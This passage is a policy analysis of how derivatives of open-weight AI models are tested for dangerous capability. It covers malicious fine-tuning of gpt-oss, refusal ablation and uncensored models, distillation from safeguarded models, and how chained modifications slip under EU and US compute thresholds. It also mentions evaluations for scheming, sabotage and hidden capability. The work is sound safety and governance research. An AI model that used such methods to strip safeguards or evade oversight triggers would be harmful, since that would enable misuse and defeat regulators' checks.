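METR describes o3 as close to the High threshold. It concentrated on ProtocolQA because that was the only one of OpenAI's four biology evaluations where o3 had not passed the expert level. The argument that o3 was below High, and therefore that a weaker gpt-oss was too, depended heavily on this 108-question test. At a score of around 40%, a single result on that many questions has a 95% margin of error of about nine points. The new TroubleshootingBench gave the argument some further support, since o3 also fell short of the expert level there.

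METR also asked OpenAI for clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI replied that it had registered internal thresholds in biology and chemistry in advance, but it did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them. The missing thresholds matter even more for a model's descendants than for the model itself. A modifier would need a large improvement to cross a threshold if the worst-case derivative scored 30 points below it, but a slightly better dataset might be enough if the gap was two points. Outsiders can see that OpenAI tried hard to raise the scores, but not how far below the thresholds they remained.

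The review was deliberately narrow. Its scope included only recommendations that OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days, and OpenAI did not ask METR to judge the model's overall abilities or whether releasing the weights was wise. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement. OpenAI checked METR's account before publication and asked METR to remove a reference to an earlier draft.

The threat model's most important omission for derivatives, given in one of METR's footnotes, is a biology start-up that does major retraining and then releases the weights. Such a company could have unpublished laboratory data and respectable reasons to share its work. Someone with a small budget could then remove the refusals from a model far more capable than the one OpenAI tested.

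*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar process. The guidance, from Concordia AI, which works on AI safety, and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, divides modifiers into four groups: ordinary users, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and well-resourced actors comparable to a model developer. Ordinary users don't need the other groups' skills because they can download what those groups publish.

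A test that assumes a single adversary with a fixed budget can underestimate the work that goes into a derivative, because groups can build on each other's published models. If ten groups spend $500,000 each, and each group after the first starts from the previous one's model, the last derivative reflects $5 million of work. To cover that derivative in advance, a tester would have to anticipate the combined work of all ten groups.

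### Inkling and other releases in 2026

Thinking Machines used a similar approach for Inkling, a model with 975 billion weights that it released on July 15, 2026. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes internal tests, outside testing by four organisations, and a fine-tuning study meant to bring out the model's worst-case abilities. Of the four organisations, FAR.AI tested for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers and for hacking. The other three looked at general misuse, conversations with vulnerable users, and whether the model might scheme or commit sabotage.

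According to Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026), the company tested versions of Inkling with suppressed refusals to estimate what the model could do without its safeguards. It concluded that Inkling did not add materially to the risk from existing open models.

OpenAI judged gpt-oss against both the High level and other open models, whereas Thinking Machines mainly asked whether Inkling would add risk beyond that of models people could already download. If those models were already dangerous, Inkling could pass that test while being just as dangerous.

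Thinking Machines partly recognises the problem. It says that finding a model doesn't extend the most dangerous abilities already available is "important but not sufficient". It also considered whether Inkling's use of images and sound, or the ease of customising it, would make harmful abilities easier to use. Customisation deserves this attention because the company encouraged people to make derivatives by offering Inkling on its own fine-tuning service from the start. The likely abilities of those derivatives were therefore a central part of the release decision.

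Tse and colleagues report that Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages. Selected security partners tested it in controlled conditions, then more people got access, and Z.AI published the weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations. A staged release gives a developer time to find problems while it can still withhold the weights. But partners learn little about the model's descendants unless they can fine-tune it as well as test it. The joint government assessment of Kimi K3 has the same limitation, since it reports no results for fine-tuned versions.

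Tse and colleagues want worst-case evaluation under adversarial fine-tuning to become standard, and they call it a necessary step before an open-weight release. In their scheme, a developer should release a model without restrictions only if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable for uncensored and maliciously fine-tuned versions too.

### Why a worst-case result goes out of date

The ways of modifying a released model change over time, even though its original weights don't. A test from 2025 measures what a strong team could achieve with the data, tools and teacher models available then. Later modifiers may do better than OpenAI even with less money.

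Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training datasets were fairly small and covered the relevant skills incompletely. Their hacking exercises included many code-breaking problems but no real flaws unknown to the software's makers. A security company with years of records on such flaws could train gpt-oss on data that OpenAI's imagined adversary didn't have.

Fine-tuning might also restore knowledge that was left out of the original model's training data. OpenAI cut several biology datasets by about half when it first trained gpt-oss. This seems to have made little difference, because gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a similar model trained without the cut. That suggests a modifier might gain little by putting the data back. But OpenAI also filtered out some documents on hazardous subjects, and it lists restoring them as a possible source of further gains that it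 didn't test. UK AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that developers have sometimes used filtering to justify open release, although fine-tuning may undo its effects.

Teacher models have improved faster. In OpenAI's hacking experiments, training gpt-oss on a stronger model's successful attempts didn't help, but that teacher was a forerunner of o3, and gpt-oss was already close to o3's level. When SecureBio tested an early version of GPT-5.5 in April 2026, with its biological content filter off, the model exceeded all the expert scores on SecureBio's question-based biology tests.

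A better teacher could make a fine-tuned model much more capable than earlier tests suggested. Kaunismaa and colleagues found that training on a safeguarded model's outputs closed about 40% of the gap in hazardous chemistry. Suppose an open model scores 40 on a test and its teacher scores 60. Closing 40% of the gap would raise the open model's score to 48. With a later teacher that scores 90, the same share would raise it to 60. Nobody has shown that the share stays at 40% as the gap widens, and a small student may not be able to learn that much. Still, a developer who tested the model with only the first teacher would have no reason to expect a score of 60.

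Better tools could also raise the limit on gpt-oss's hacking performance, because the model failed at hacking mostly through general weaknesses as an agent. Wallace and colleagues ran it with simple software, and cite earlier work in which a more elaborate set-up, with one agent handing tasks to others, improved hacking performance. Anyone who downloads such software can use it with an old model without changing the model's weights.

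New training methods are harder to anticipate. Even a thorough test of Kimi K3 would have missed K3.1 Pro's jump in hacking skill unless the tester had simulated training on a similar scale. A tester may also leave out a whole type of modification. OpenAI mainly used reinforcement learning and did not report trying merges, so its result is weak evidence of what gpt-oss might gain from being merged with a related model that has different skills.

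A model's training history affects how long its test results are likely to hold. Wallace and colleagues didn't expect dramatic general gains in gpt-oss because it had already been through extensive reinforcement learning. A less thoroughly trained model probably has more untapped ability, so its developer should expect people who later modify it to bring some of that out.

Tse and colleagues recommend testing again after a material change in training data, later training methods, model design, tools and agent abilities, or the form of release. Most of these are changes a developer makes to its own product. For weights that are already public, it would make sense to retest after outside events too: the arrival of a much stronger teacher, a new public dataset on a hazardous subject, or a large improvement in the software people use to run agents. The developer couldn't recall the weights after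 a bad result, but the result could help hosting platforms decide which model family to watch, give defenders some warning, and change the developer's decision about the next release.

### Marginal and absolute risk

Absolute risk is the harm a model could help someone cause. Marginal risk is the part of that harm that people couldn't cause with what they can already get elsewhere. A model can have high absolute risk and almost no marginal risk.

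Marginal risk can change while the model stays the same, as it did during OpenAI's tests. SecureBio found that the maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better than DeepSeek R1-0528, the strongest open model it could use for comparison. Within a few weeks, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out, and gpt-oss had equals on several of the tests. After adding the new models to its comparison, OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss would not significantly advance what open models could do in hazardous biology.

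For hacking, the study compared gpt-oss only with o3, a closed model, so it didn't measure how much gpt-oss would add beyond what other open models could already do. Later figures from the US government's CAISI suggest that it added some capability. On two hacking benchmarks, gpt-oss scored 42.2 and 49.5, while DeepSeek R1-0528 scored 36.0 and 35.5.

When considering one release alone, it is often reasonable to judge its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to that of existing models. If equally capable models are already free to download, withholding one more hardly hinders an attacker, while researchers and defenders lose its benefits.

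If every developer reasons this way, small increases can add up to a dangerous level of capability. Suppose the danger threshold is a score of 50 and the best open model scores 30. If each new release adds three points, the seventh scores 51 and crosses the threshold, even though each developer could reasonably call its increase over the previous model small. Wallace and colleagues warn about this problem and say that developers should consider absolute risk as well.

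Developers also use open models to build new ones. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that Inkling's final training phase used data generated by existing open models, including Kimi K2.5. An open model that adds almost no risk when released may still make the next one cheaper to build.

The choice of comparison can also hide how useful a model is to attackers. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 was well below the leading closed models at hacking, but they tested the US models with safeguards switched off, and the public versions have them on. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The weaker K3 might therefore be more useful than a closed model to an attacker who can't get past the closed model's safeguards.

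Tse and colleagues suggest lighter checks for models well below the closed frontier, such as simplified evaluation and self-governance by the community. This saves effort on models that are clearly harmless. As the frontier rises, though, a model that would have caused alarm a year earlier could receive only a light check. Tse and colleagues also recommend that developers periodically review whether the combined effect of many releases has changed the appropriate threshold. A simpler protection would be to compare each new model's worst-case derivative with a fixed reference, such as the best open model of a chosen year. OpenAI already does something similar for its High level, measuring a model's help against the tools of 2021.

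## Who has to test a modified model, and can a small fine-tuner do it?

Hardly anyone who modifies an open-weight model has a legal duty to test it for dangerous capability. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois decide which developers have to act mainly by the amount of computation used in training, and an ordinary fine-tune uses far too little to qualify. A small fine-tuner can still compare a modified model with its parent on public exam questions for under $100 of computing. Testing whether the modified model gives better help with a weapon requires specialists, private questions and simulated networks, which few small teams have.

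### Europe's one-third rule

The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, usually whoever develops it and puts it on the European market. Every provider has some paperwork to do, but only providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them for dangers, including through adversarial testing, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations (single additions or multiplications).

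The Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies another company's model becomes a provider too. Under the European Commission (2025) guidelines, they do only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's practical test is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute that went into the original model.

If a modifier can't find out or estimate how much compute went into training the parent model, the Commission uses a third of a fixed figure instead. That comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations (a third of 10²⁵) for a parent with systemic risk, and about 3.3 × 10²² (a third of 10²³) for any other general-purpose parent.

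A modifier who crosses the line doesn't always have to test the model for dangers. If the parent model had no systemic risk, the modifier normally has to document the change, adopt a copyright policy and summarise the new training data, though releasing the model as open source can remove the documentation duty. If the parent did have systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and evaluate the model.

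The Commission reasons that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk. This suggests that the developer should foresee the effects of smaller ones, which is roughly what OpenAI attempted with gpt-oss. But in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (2025), a study for the Commission's research service, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues knew of no way to put an upper limit in advance on how much a given amount of fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour, and doubted that one would appear soon.

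The one-third rule seems not to have changed in 2026. That year's amendment to the Act, the Digital Omnibus, postponed rules for high-risk AI systems, and by October the Commission had still not requested technical standards for general-purpose models, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated that month. But enforcement changed on August 2, when the Commission gained the power to evaluate models itself, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

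The Commission could still regulate a dangerous derivative made with little compute. Its guidelines aren't binding, it promises to look at each case, and it can designate a model as a systemic risk on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. But someone has to notice the derivative first. The Act may also not apply to hobbyists, because its rules cover models supplied in the course of a commercial activity, and sharing a model for free may not count as one.

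### How far an ordinary fine-tune falls short

For large language models, the Commission suggests a standard estimate of training compute: 6 × the number of weights × the number of training tokens. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations

A third of that is about 1.3 × 10²⁵. Now suppose someone fine-tunes the model on 10 million tokens, about as much text as a hundred novels:

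6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × 10⁷ ≈ 2.4 × 10¹⁹ operations

This is about half a million times too little to make the fine-tuner a provider, which would take about 5.2 trillion tokens, a third of what Meta used.

The gap in cost is just as wide. In one of its worked examples, the Commission assumes that an Nvidia H100 chip can do 989 trillion operations a second and that training achieves half of that. At that speed, and at the roughly $4 per chip-hour implied by the protein experiments described earlier, the fine-tune would cost about $54 and a modification large enough to trigger the rule about $28 million. Real costs would be higher, because a model this size has to run on many chips at once, which wastes some chip time.

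Some of the most worrying modifications need very little compute. Greenblatt and colleagues often recovered most of a hidden coding skill by fine-tuning on one good answer, and refusal ablation involves no training. Merging also adds little to the total. The Commission counts the compute used to train the models whose weights go into a merge, but five fine-tunes of Llama 3.1 405B on 10 million tokens each would add only 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. In distillation, a developer must count the compute spent generating private training data but not the compute that trained the teacher model.

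A series of modifications could also escape the one-third threshold. If five groups build on one another's work and each adds a tenth of the original model's training compute, the additions total half the original compute, but no single group has used a third. Casper and colleagues note that open-weight models often go through many stages of modification in different jurisdictions, which makes it harder to decide who is accountable for harm.

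### California, New York and Illinois

The three US state laws start at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure for systemic risk. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) states that this total includes the original training and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications.

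The law's duties fall on a frontier developer, defined as a person who has used, or intends to use, that much compute to train the model. Fine-tuning a frontier model does not by itself create these duties, and someone who adds 2.4 × 10¹⁹ operations to another company's model has used far less compute than that.

The two definitions leave a gap. Suppose one company trains an open model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and another adds 3 × 10²⁵. The result is a frontier model because it took 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations in total. But on the plain wording of the law, neither company is a frontier developer, whereas a single company that did both steps would be.

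Under SB 53, even frontier developers have limited duties unless their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. Smaller ones must publish basic facts such as the release date and intended uses. Large ones must publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarise their assessments for each new or substantially modified frontier model. The law may also cover derivatives indirectly, because it defines deploying a model as making it available for use, modification or copying. Arguably, then, a large company that releases a frontier model's weights should assess what others could turn the model into.

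The New York State Legislature's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses nearly the same definitions and exempts academic research at the state's universities. Companies that only host other developers' models or build applications on them have no duties as frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

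The first version of New York's law also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation used more than $5 million of compute, as JD Supra describes. The 2026 amendment removed that provision, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model with enough compute, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

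Illinois's SB 315 closely follows the California and New York definitions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The law adds a yearly independent audit for large frontier developers. Latham & Watkins describe this as a compliance audit, which differs from an outside test of what a model can do.

Only a handful of models now exceed 10²⁶ training operations. Analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. More large developers will then have to assess the models they release, but someone who fine-tunes one of those models on a small budget will still have no duty to test the result.

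### Counting compute or measuring change

Compute is a convenient trigger because developers can estimate it before training. A Commission spokesperson told The Stack that companies should find the Commission's 10²³ criterion for general-purpose models fairly easy to apply. SB 53 requires California officials to review its definitions every year from 2027. They must consider whether people can tell in advance that a definition covers them, how simple the definition is, and whether outsiders can verify it. Compute does well on the first two criteria but worse on the third, because an outsider who downloads a derivative usually has to rely on its maker's word for how much training it had.

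Fixed thresholds also go out of date. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments wanted the 10²⁵ threshold updated because it dated from 2023 and tens of models would soon pass it.

More fundamentally, compute measures the effort put into a modification, not its effect. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose measuring the effect directly. A tester would score the parent and derivative on several broad abilities and add up the sizes of the differences, whether gains or losses.

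Suppose four abilities are each scored from 0 to 1. One derivative differs from its parent by 0.2 on all four, for a total of 0.8. Another improves by 0.6 on only one ability, for a total of 0.6. Summing the differences ranks the first as more changed, though the second may be more worrying. Taking the largest single difference would rank the second higher, by 0.6 to 0.2. Pacchiardi and colleagues considered that measure but preferred the sum, which better tracks a series of small modifications.

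They wanted to decide when a derivative is a new general-purpose model, so the preference makes sense. A rule about danger should count only capability gains, because a derivative that has lost knowledge of chemistry has also changed a lot, but that loss doesn't make it more dangerous. The rule should also score hazardous subjects separately.

Pacchiardi and colleagues also describe a finer comparison, which checks how closely the two models agree on each multiple-choice question and corrects for chance:

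agreement score = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If observed agreement is 0.85 and chance agreement is 0.60, the score is 0.25 / 0.40, or about 0.63. A score of 1 means perfect agreement. On a set of biology questions, a low score would mean that fine-tuning had changed the model's answers, but not necessarily improved them. The comparison would suit a small fine-tuner as a first check, because it needs no experts and produces no dangerous text.

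If the duty to test a derivative depends on how much its behaviour has changed, someone must test it to find out whether the duty applies. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore suggest using signs that are easier to check, such as the type of modification and the amount of data, once experiments have shown which of them predict a change in behaviour. For dangerous capability, the subject of the training data looks more useful than the amount. A fine-tuner knows before training whether the data is about viruses or software flaws. A trigger based on subject would still miss cases such as the chemistry experiment by Kaunismaa and colleagues, in which the training data looked harmless.

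### What a careful test would cost a small team

Computing power is the easiest part of testing to buy. With *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, one machine with eight H100 chips can remove refusals from models with up to about 300 billion weights and test the modified models. At $4 per chip-hour, the machine costs about $32 an hour, and a multiple-choice test may take only an hour or two. The toolkit can't remove refusals from quantised models or from models too large for one machine, which rules out derivatives of Kimi K3.

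Tests of long tasks cost much more. Suppose the parent and derivative each attempt every one of 50 hacking exercises ten times. If an attempt takes an hour on the eight-chip machine, the 1,000 attempts cost about $32,000. Running several attempts at once would reduce the bill, but someone still has to build the simulated networks and check that the exercises work.

Expert judgement adds to the cost. In the study by Kaunismaa and colleagues, experts compared 120 pairs of chemistry answers. If a specialist needs 15 minutes per pair and charges $150 an hour, that many comparisons would cost $4,500, and a careful tester would want more than one specialist. A small software team may also not know any virologists, or may not know enough virology to choose the right one.

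Even a fine-tuner who can pay for testing may not be able to get the right questions. Dombrowski and colleagues wanted to use realistic dangerous requests with expert answers, but they knew of no such test and warned that publishing one could be a serious security risk. A fine-tuner who can't access private tests is therefore limited to rough substitutes.

A small team will probably also be worse than a large developer at eliciting a model's full capabilities, and might publish a reassuringly low score as a result. If other people rely on that score, publishing it could be worse than publishing nothing.

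Testing can also create legal risks. Someone who asks an uncensored model for weapon instructions, to see how good they are, then possesses those instructions. In the UK, the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to possess information likely to be useful to a terrorist without a reasonable excuse. The Act recognises academic research as an excuse. A large company can ask its lawyers about its tests before it starts, but a hobbyist might have to persuade a court that a home experiment qualified.

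A fine-tuner who runs a test well still has no definite threshold to compare the score with, since OpenAI hasn't disclosed its internal thresholds. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by its consequences, such as death or serious injury to more than 50 people or over $1 billion in damage, and gives no corresponding test score. A small fine-tuner can therefore show that a derivative scores higher than its parent, but not that it is below the danger threshold.

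### Where a small fine-tuner could get help

A small fine-tuner can run a first check with free software, because FAR.AI has published the code for its toolkit and the WMDP questions are public. For more than that, they need an organisation with private tests and experienced staff. SecureBio and FAR.AI have tested models for large developers, and UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, but those were major releases, and a hobbyist's derivative is unlikely to get the same attention. The EU's model evaluation unit had 36 staff just before its new powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), while Hugging Face was gaining about 2,500 models a day.

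A shared testing service could be a better use of scarce expertise. A fine-tuner would submit the weights, or just a LoRA adapter, and the service would run its tests and return a result. The questions would stay secret, and the fine-tuner would never handle the hazardous answers. The service would need to run each set of tests on a parent model only once and could reuse the scores for every derivative. The parent's developer could reasonably pay for some of this, since it benefits when people build on its model and may already have suitable tests.

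Someone could misuse such a service to find the most dangerous of hundreds of merges, which is hard to do alone. The service could limit this by checking who submits models, capping submissions and reporting only whether a derivative shows a clear gain in dangerous capabilities over its parent. A malicious maker would still learn something from a positive result, so the service would need a policy on when to withhold positive results.

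### Better model cards, and sparing harmless models

Fine-tuners could report more without running a full test. Even large developers leave useful information out of model cards, the documents they usually use to describe their models. Casper and colleagues note that cards often omit how much training data the developer filtered out. Without that information, a fine-tuner can't tell whether new data might restore knowledge the developer had withheld. Hobbyists have less time and usually no duty to test, so they probably report even less about safety, though this is a guess.

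A useful model card for a derivative could be short. It could name the exact parent, describe the subjects and amount of the new training data, and give the parent's and derivative's scores on the same public questions. The fine-tuner already knows everything except the scores.

Requiring a full test of every derivative would be hard to justify. At $1,000 per test, testing the 2,500 models uploaded to Hugging Face each day would cost about $900 million a year. Much of that would be spent testing translation tools, image generators and repackaged copies of already-tested models. The European Commission defends its one-third rule partly as a way to let most developers build on existing models without excessive burden. The duty would also fall mainly on conscientious people, because someone who meant to publish a dangerous model could ignore it or upload the model anonymously.

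California's legislators likewise wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but they wrote into SB 53 that such companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state may then need more legislation.

Requiring tests for only the 1% of uploads that seemed most likely to add dangerous ability would be much cheaper, at about $91 million a year if each test cost $10,000. These uploads would likely include derivatives trained on hazardous biology or software attacks, especially if their parent models were already close to a threshold. METR's example of a biology start-up that retrains a model and releases the weights would be an obvious case. The start-up could use well under a third of the compute used to train its parent model, yet it would have the money for a proper test and biologists to help judge the answers.

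## What can a model's description and family tree reveal?

A hosting platform can often find out, without running a model, which models it was built from, what data it was trained on and whether its maker removed its refusals. This information doesn't measure what the model can do, but it can help the platform choose which few uploads to test properly and skip thousands of repackaged copies.

### What a host can read

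Every upload has a name, and many have a model card, which may identify the parent model and the training datasets. A separate configuration file describes the model's design. Someone who merges models can also publish the recipe, which lists the source models, the merging method and the scale for each source.

Some makers advertise a worrying purpose. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) found 413 uncensored models on Hugging Face whose descriptions or tags mentioned offensive cybersecurity. They used a keyword search, which shows what the makers claimed but not whether the models were good at hacking.

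Most uploaders disclose little about their models. According to Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025), in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, more than half of the models on Hugging Face had no model card, and fewer than 30% named a parent model.

Even a description that correctly names a model's parent can leave out important ancestors. Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) traced the ancestry of 15 model families by hand in *Model Maps* and recorded 2,778 links, some of them nine steps back. The developers of OLMo 3, an unusually well-documented open model, avoided using Meta's Llama models directly because of the licence, but their training data included questions rewritten by Llama, which reached OLMo 3 through two other groups' datasets. Similarly, a stronger teacher model could go unnoticed if a fine-tuner names only the dataset that contains the teacher's answers.

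### How UFinder spreads labels through a family tree

Lin and colleagues built UFinder to find uncensored models whose makers don't label them that way. It treats a model as probably uncensored if it was fine-tuned from an uncensored parent on a toxic dataset.

The team first collected 17,104 language models, mostly by searching Hugging Face for 15 terms such as "uncensored" and "NSFW", along with 1,309 related datasets. They built a graph that links one item to another if the second came from the first, for example by fine-tuning, merging, compression or copying. Another AI model turned each item's description and stated origins into a list of 4,096 numbers.

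Next, the team labelled a small set of seeds: 1,218 uncensored models, 1,218 models with safety training, and 171 datasets. Of the datasets, 50 contained toxic material, 39 had been stripped of refusals and ethical content, and 82 had been cleaned up for safety.

A graph neural network then learned from the seeds how to label everything else. It combines the numbers that describe each model's neighbours, and learns how much weight to give each neighbour. Suppose a single number from 0 to 1 stood for how uncensored an item looks. If a model with an empty card had a parent at 0.6 and a dataset at 0.95, with weights of 0.3 and 0.7, the model would get 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.95 ≈ 0.85. The real network does this with thousands of numbers at once.

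UFinder flagged 11,598 of the 17,104 models. One was ToxicHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B, whose card lists a toxic training dataset but doesn't mention missing safeguards. It answered 93% of harmful prompts when the team tested it.

### How far to trust the flags

On the labelled models, UFinder did much better than simpler methods:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Searching for words such as "uncensored" | 74.2% |
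| Asking Llama-3.3-70B to judge each description | 85.4% |
| Simple spreading of labels along the links | 87.0% |
| UFinder | 98.9% |

The labelled models were probably easier to classify than the rest, though. The uncensored ones came from a directory of uncensored models and from models tagged "uncensored", while the others came from established organisations that described their safety training. UFinder uses those same descriptions as input. It wasn't compared with a classifier trained on the descriptions alone, so it's hard to say how much the family tree adds. Removing the datasets from the graph lowered accuracy only to 98.3%.

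Running the flagged models is a better check. Lin and colleagues tested 84 of them on 55 harmful prompts each and confirmed all 84 as uncensored. On average, these models answered 69% of the prompts without a known refusal phrase, compared with 23% for 22 models with safeguards.

When *n* random checks find no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/*n*, or 3.6% for 84 checks. But the team didn't choose the 84 models at random. They picked 12 for each of four ways of making an uncensored model, then added the models those came from. Compressed copies made up three quarters of the models UFinder flagged, and 12 clean checks only put the limit for them at about 25%. Their true error rate is probably much lower, because compression rarely restores refusals. In the same tests, compressed models answered 68% of the prompts and their parents answered 72%.

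The 84 checks don't measure how many uncensored models UFinder missed. About 92% of the models in the graph were found by searching for terms like "uncensored", so a model with a bland name and an empty card would probably never have entered it. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that makers can hide or falsify their models' descriptions, and they treat their count as a lower bound. UFinder also missed OrpoLlama-3-8B-instruct-uncensored, which had "uncensored" in its name but no description or links.

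UFinder also flags models that were never trained to refuse. The most downloaded model on its list is Mistral-7B-v0.1, an ordinary base model with almost 20 million downloads. Another is gpt-neo-125m, which has an eighth as many weights as the smallest Llama in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* and is very unlikely to help anyone build a weapon. UFinder therefore detects missing refusals rather than dangerous ability. It could miss a derivative that was trained on advanced virology but still refused dangerous requests.

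A host could also use the same kind of graph to label models by the subject of their training data. Experts could mark a few hundred datasets by subject, such as virology or software attacks, and the network could identify models likely to have trained on similar material. The labels would still describe only a model's training, not what it can do, since a small model may learn very little from an advanced dataset.

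### Finding a parent from the weights

If the uploader doesn't name the parent model, an evaluator can often identify it by comparing weights. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, so a derivative's weights stay much closer to its parent's than to an unrelated model's. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen, 2024) used this similarity to reconstruct whole family trees.

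One method measures the distance between two models by comparing the weights in each layer and averaging the results. In one tree of 21 models, this distance had a correlation of 0.99 with the number of steps between models.

Distance can't show which model came first, so the method uses kurtosis, a measure of how many extreme values the weights contain. Kurtosis tends to fall during fine-tuning. An algorithm then chooses the set of parent-to-child links with the smallest total distance, adding a penalty for any link that seems to run from child to parent.

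Suppose models A and B are 2 units apart, B and C are 3 apart, and A and C are 5 apart. The shortest way to connect all three is through B. If A has the highest kurtosis and C the lowest, someone probably fine-tuned A to make B, and then B to make C.

The team tested the method on four collections of 105 image models. It got between 83% and 100% of the links right, doing worst when a collection mixed full fine-tuning with LoRA. Compression made little difference. Quantising half the models lowered accuracy by less than 1%, and deleting 90% of the weights lowered it by about 4%.

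These were all image models, and the researchers gave the method the number of families and identified which models were fine-tunes. Hugging Face also has 3.2 million models, so checking every pair would take about five trillion comparisons. A host could use less computation by comparing each new upload with the well-known releases of the same design. That would also catch someone who falsely declared a weak or harmless parent.

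Merges are harder to trace because they have several parents, while this method assigns only one. A preliminary experiment by Horwitz and colleagues suggested that both parents of a merge can be identified, but the later atlas paper still describes merging and distillation as largely unexplored. In distillation, the teacher supplies text but no weights, so comparing weights would normally identify the student's parent and miss the source of the new skill.

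### Finding a parent from the answers

Related models also tend to give similar answers. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) tests for this with short random prompts that have no obvious next word. It counts how often a derivative and a suspected parent continue with the same token, then compares that rate with the derivative's agreement with unrelated control models.

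If a derivative agrees with the suspected parent on 400 of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 300, the gap is 10 percentage points. The standard error is about 2.1 points, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. A model is identified as the parent only if the derivative agrees with it significantly more often than with any control.

On two collections of models with up to 4 billion weights, the test found 80–90% of the derivatives, and 90–95% of the parents it identified were correct. With more prompts, the test found more derivatives but also produced more false matches, because it began to pick up similarities between unrelated models. With only four random controls, precision fell to 55% on one collection and below 10% on the other.

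A newer test looks for mistakes that a model shares with its parent, much as a teacher might spot copied homework. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) starts with 3,000 multiple-choice questions and picks 40 on which the parent reliably chooses a wrong answer that an unrelated model seldom chooses. In one example, Qwen2.5-7B's chat version gave the same answer as its parent on 39 of the 40 questions, while an unrelated Qwen model did so on 10.

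Across 56 models, including merges and distilled models, Stemma found 87.8% of related pairs while wrongly matching 1% of unrelated ones. Its AUROC, the chance that a test scores a random related pair above a random unrelated pair, was 0.967, where 0.5 is guessing. The older test by Nikolić and colleagues scored only 0.556 on the same models, apparently mainly because some received plain text and others received prompts in a chat format. When every model got plain text, the older test scored 0.988 and Stemma 0.965, though Stemma still found more related pairs at the 1% limit on wrong matches. A host with the weights can give any model plain text, so the older test may work well for it.

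Even at a 1% error rate, a host that compares an upload with 100 unrelated families should expect about one false match. The results for distilled models concern the student's family, so they don't show that Stemma can identify a teacher.

Nikolić and colleagues warn that heavy retraining can make a derivative too different from its parent to recognise, and neither team tested cases where makers deliberately hide a model's origins. Heavy retraining is also one of the most likely ways to add ability, so a host shouldn't treat a capable model as low priority just because no parent is found.

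### Which models to test first

Models in the same family tend to perform similarly. Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues studied 17,500 relatives of Mistral-7B, only 300 of which had known scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. The average score of a model's five nearest relatives predicted its own score with a mean error of about 3 points, compared with 8.5 points for a simple baseline.

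A model's family tree is useful for guessing what a typical derivative can do, but a dangerous gain is a departure from the family pattern, as Kimi K3.1 Pro's jump in hacking skill was. Family trees are therefore better used to decide what to test than to replace testing.

The evidence in earlier sections suggests an order, though it is a proposal and not a procedure that anyone has shown to work:

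| Derivative | Reason for its place | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| Strong parent, further trained on virology or software attacks | Could gain ability that the parent's tests didn't cover | Highest |
| Merge of a biology specialist and a strong reasoning model | Could combine skills that no source had together | High |
| Capable model with no identifiable parent | No earlier test results apply | High |
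| Very small model trained on virology | Hazardous subject, but a weak starting point | Medium |
| Uncensored copy of a parent that was tested without refusals | The parent's results mostly apply | Low |
| Compressed copy of a tested model | Almost the same model | Lowest |

The "strong parent" in the first row should mean one that comes close to a danger threshold when it doesn't refuse.

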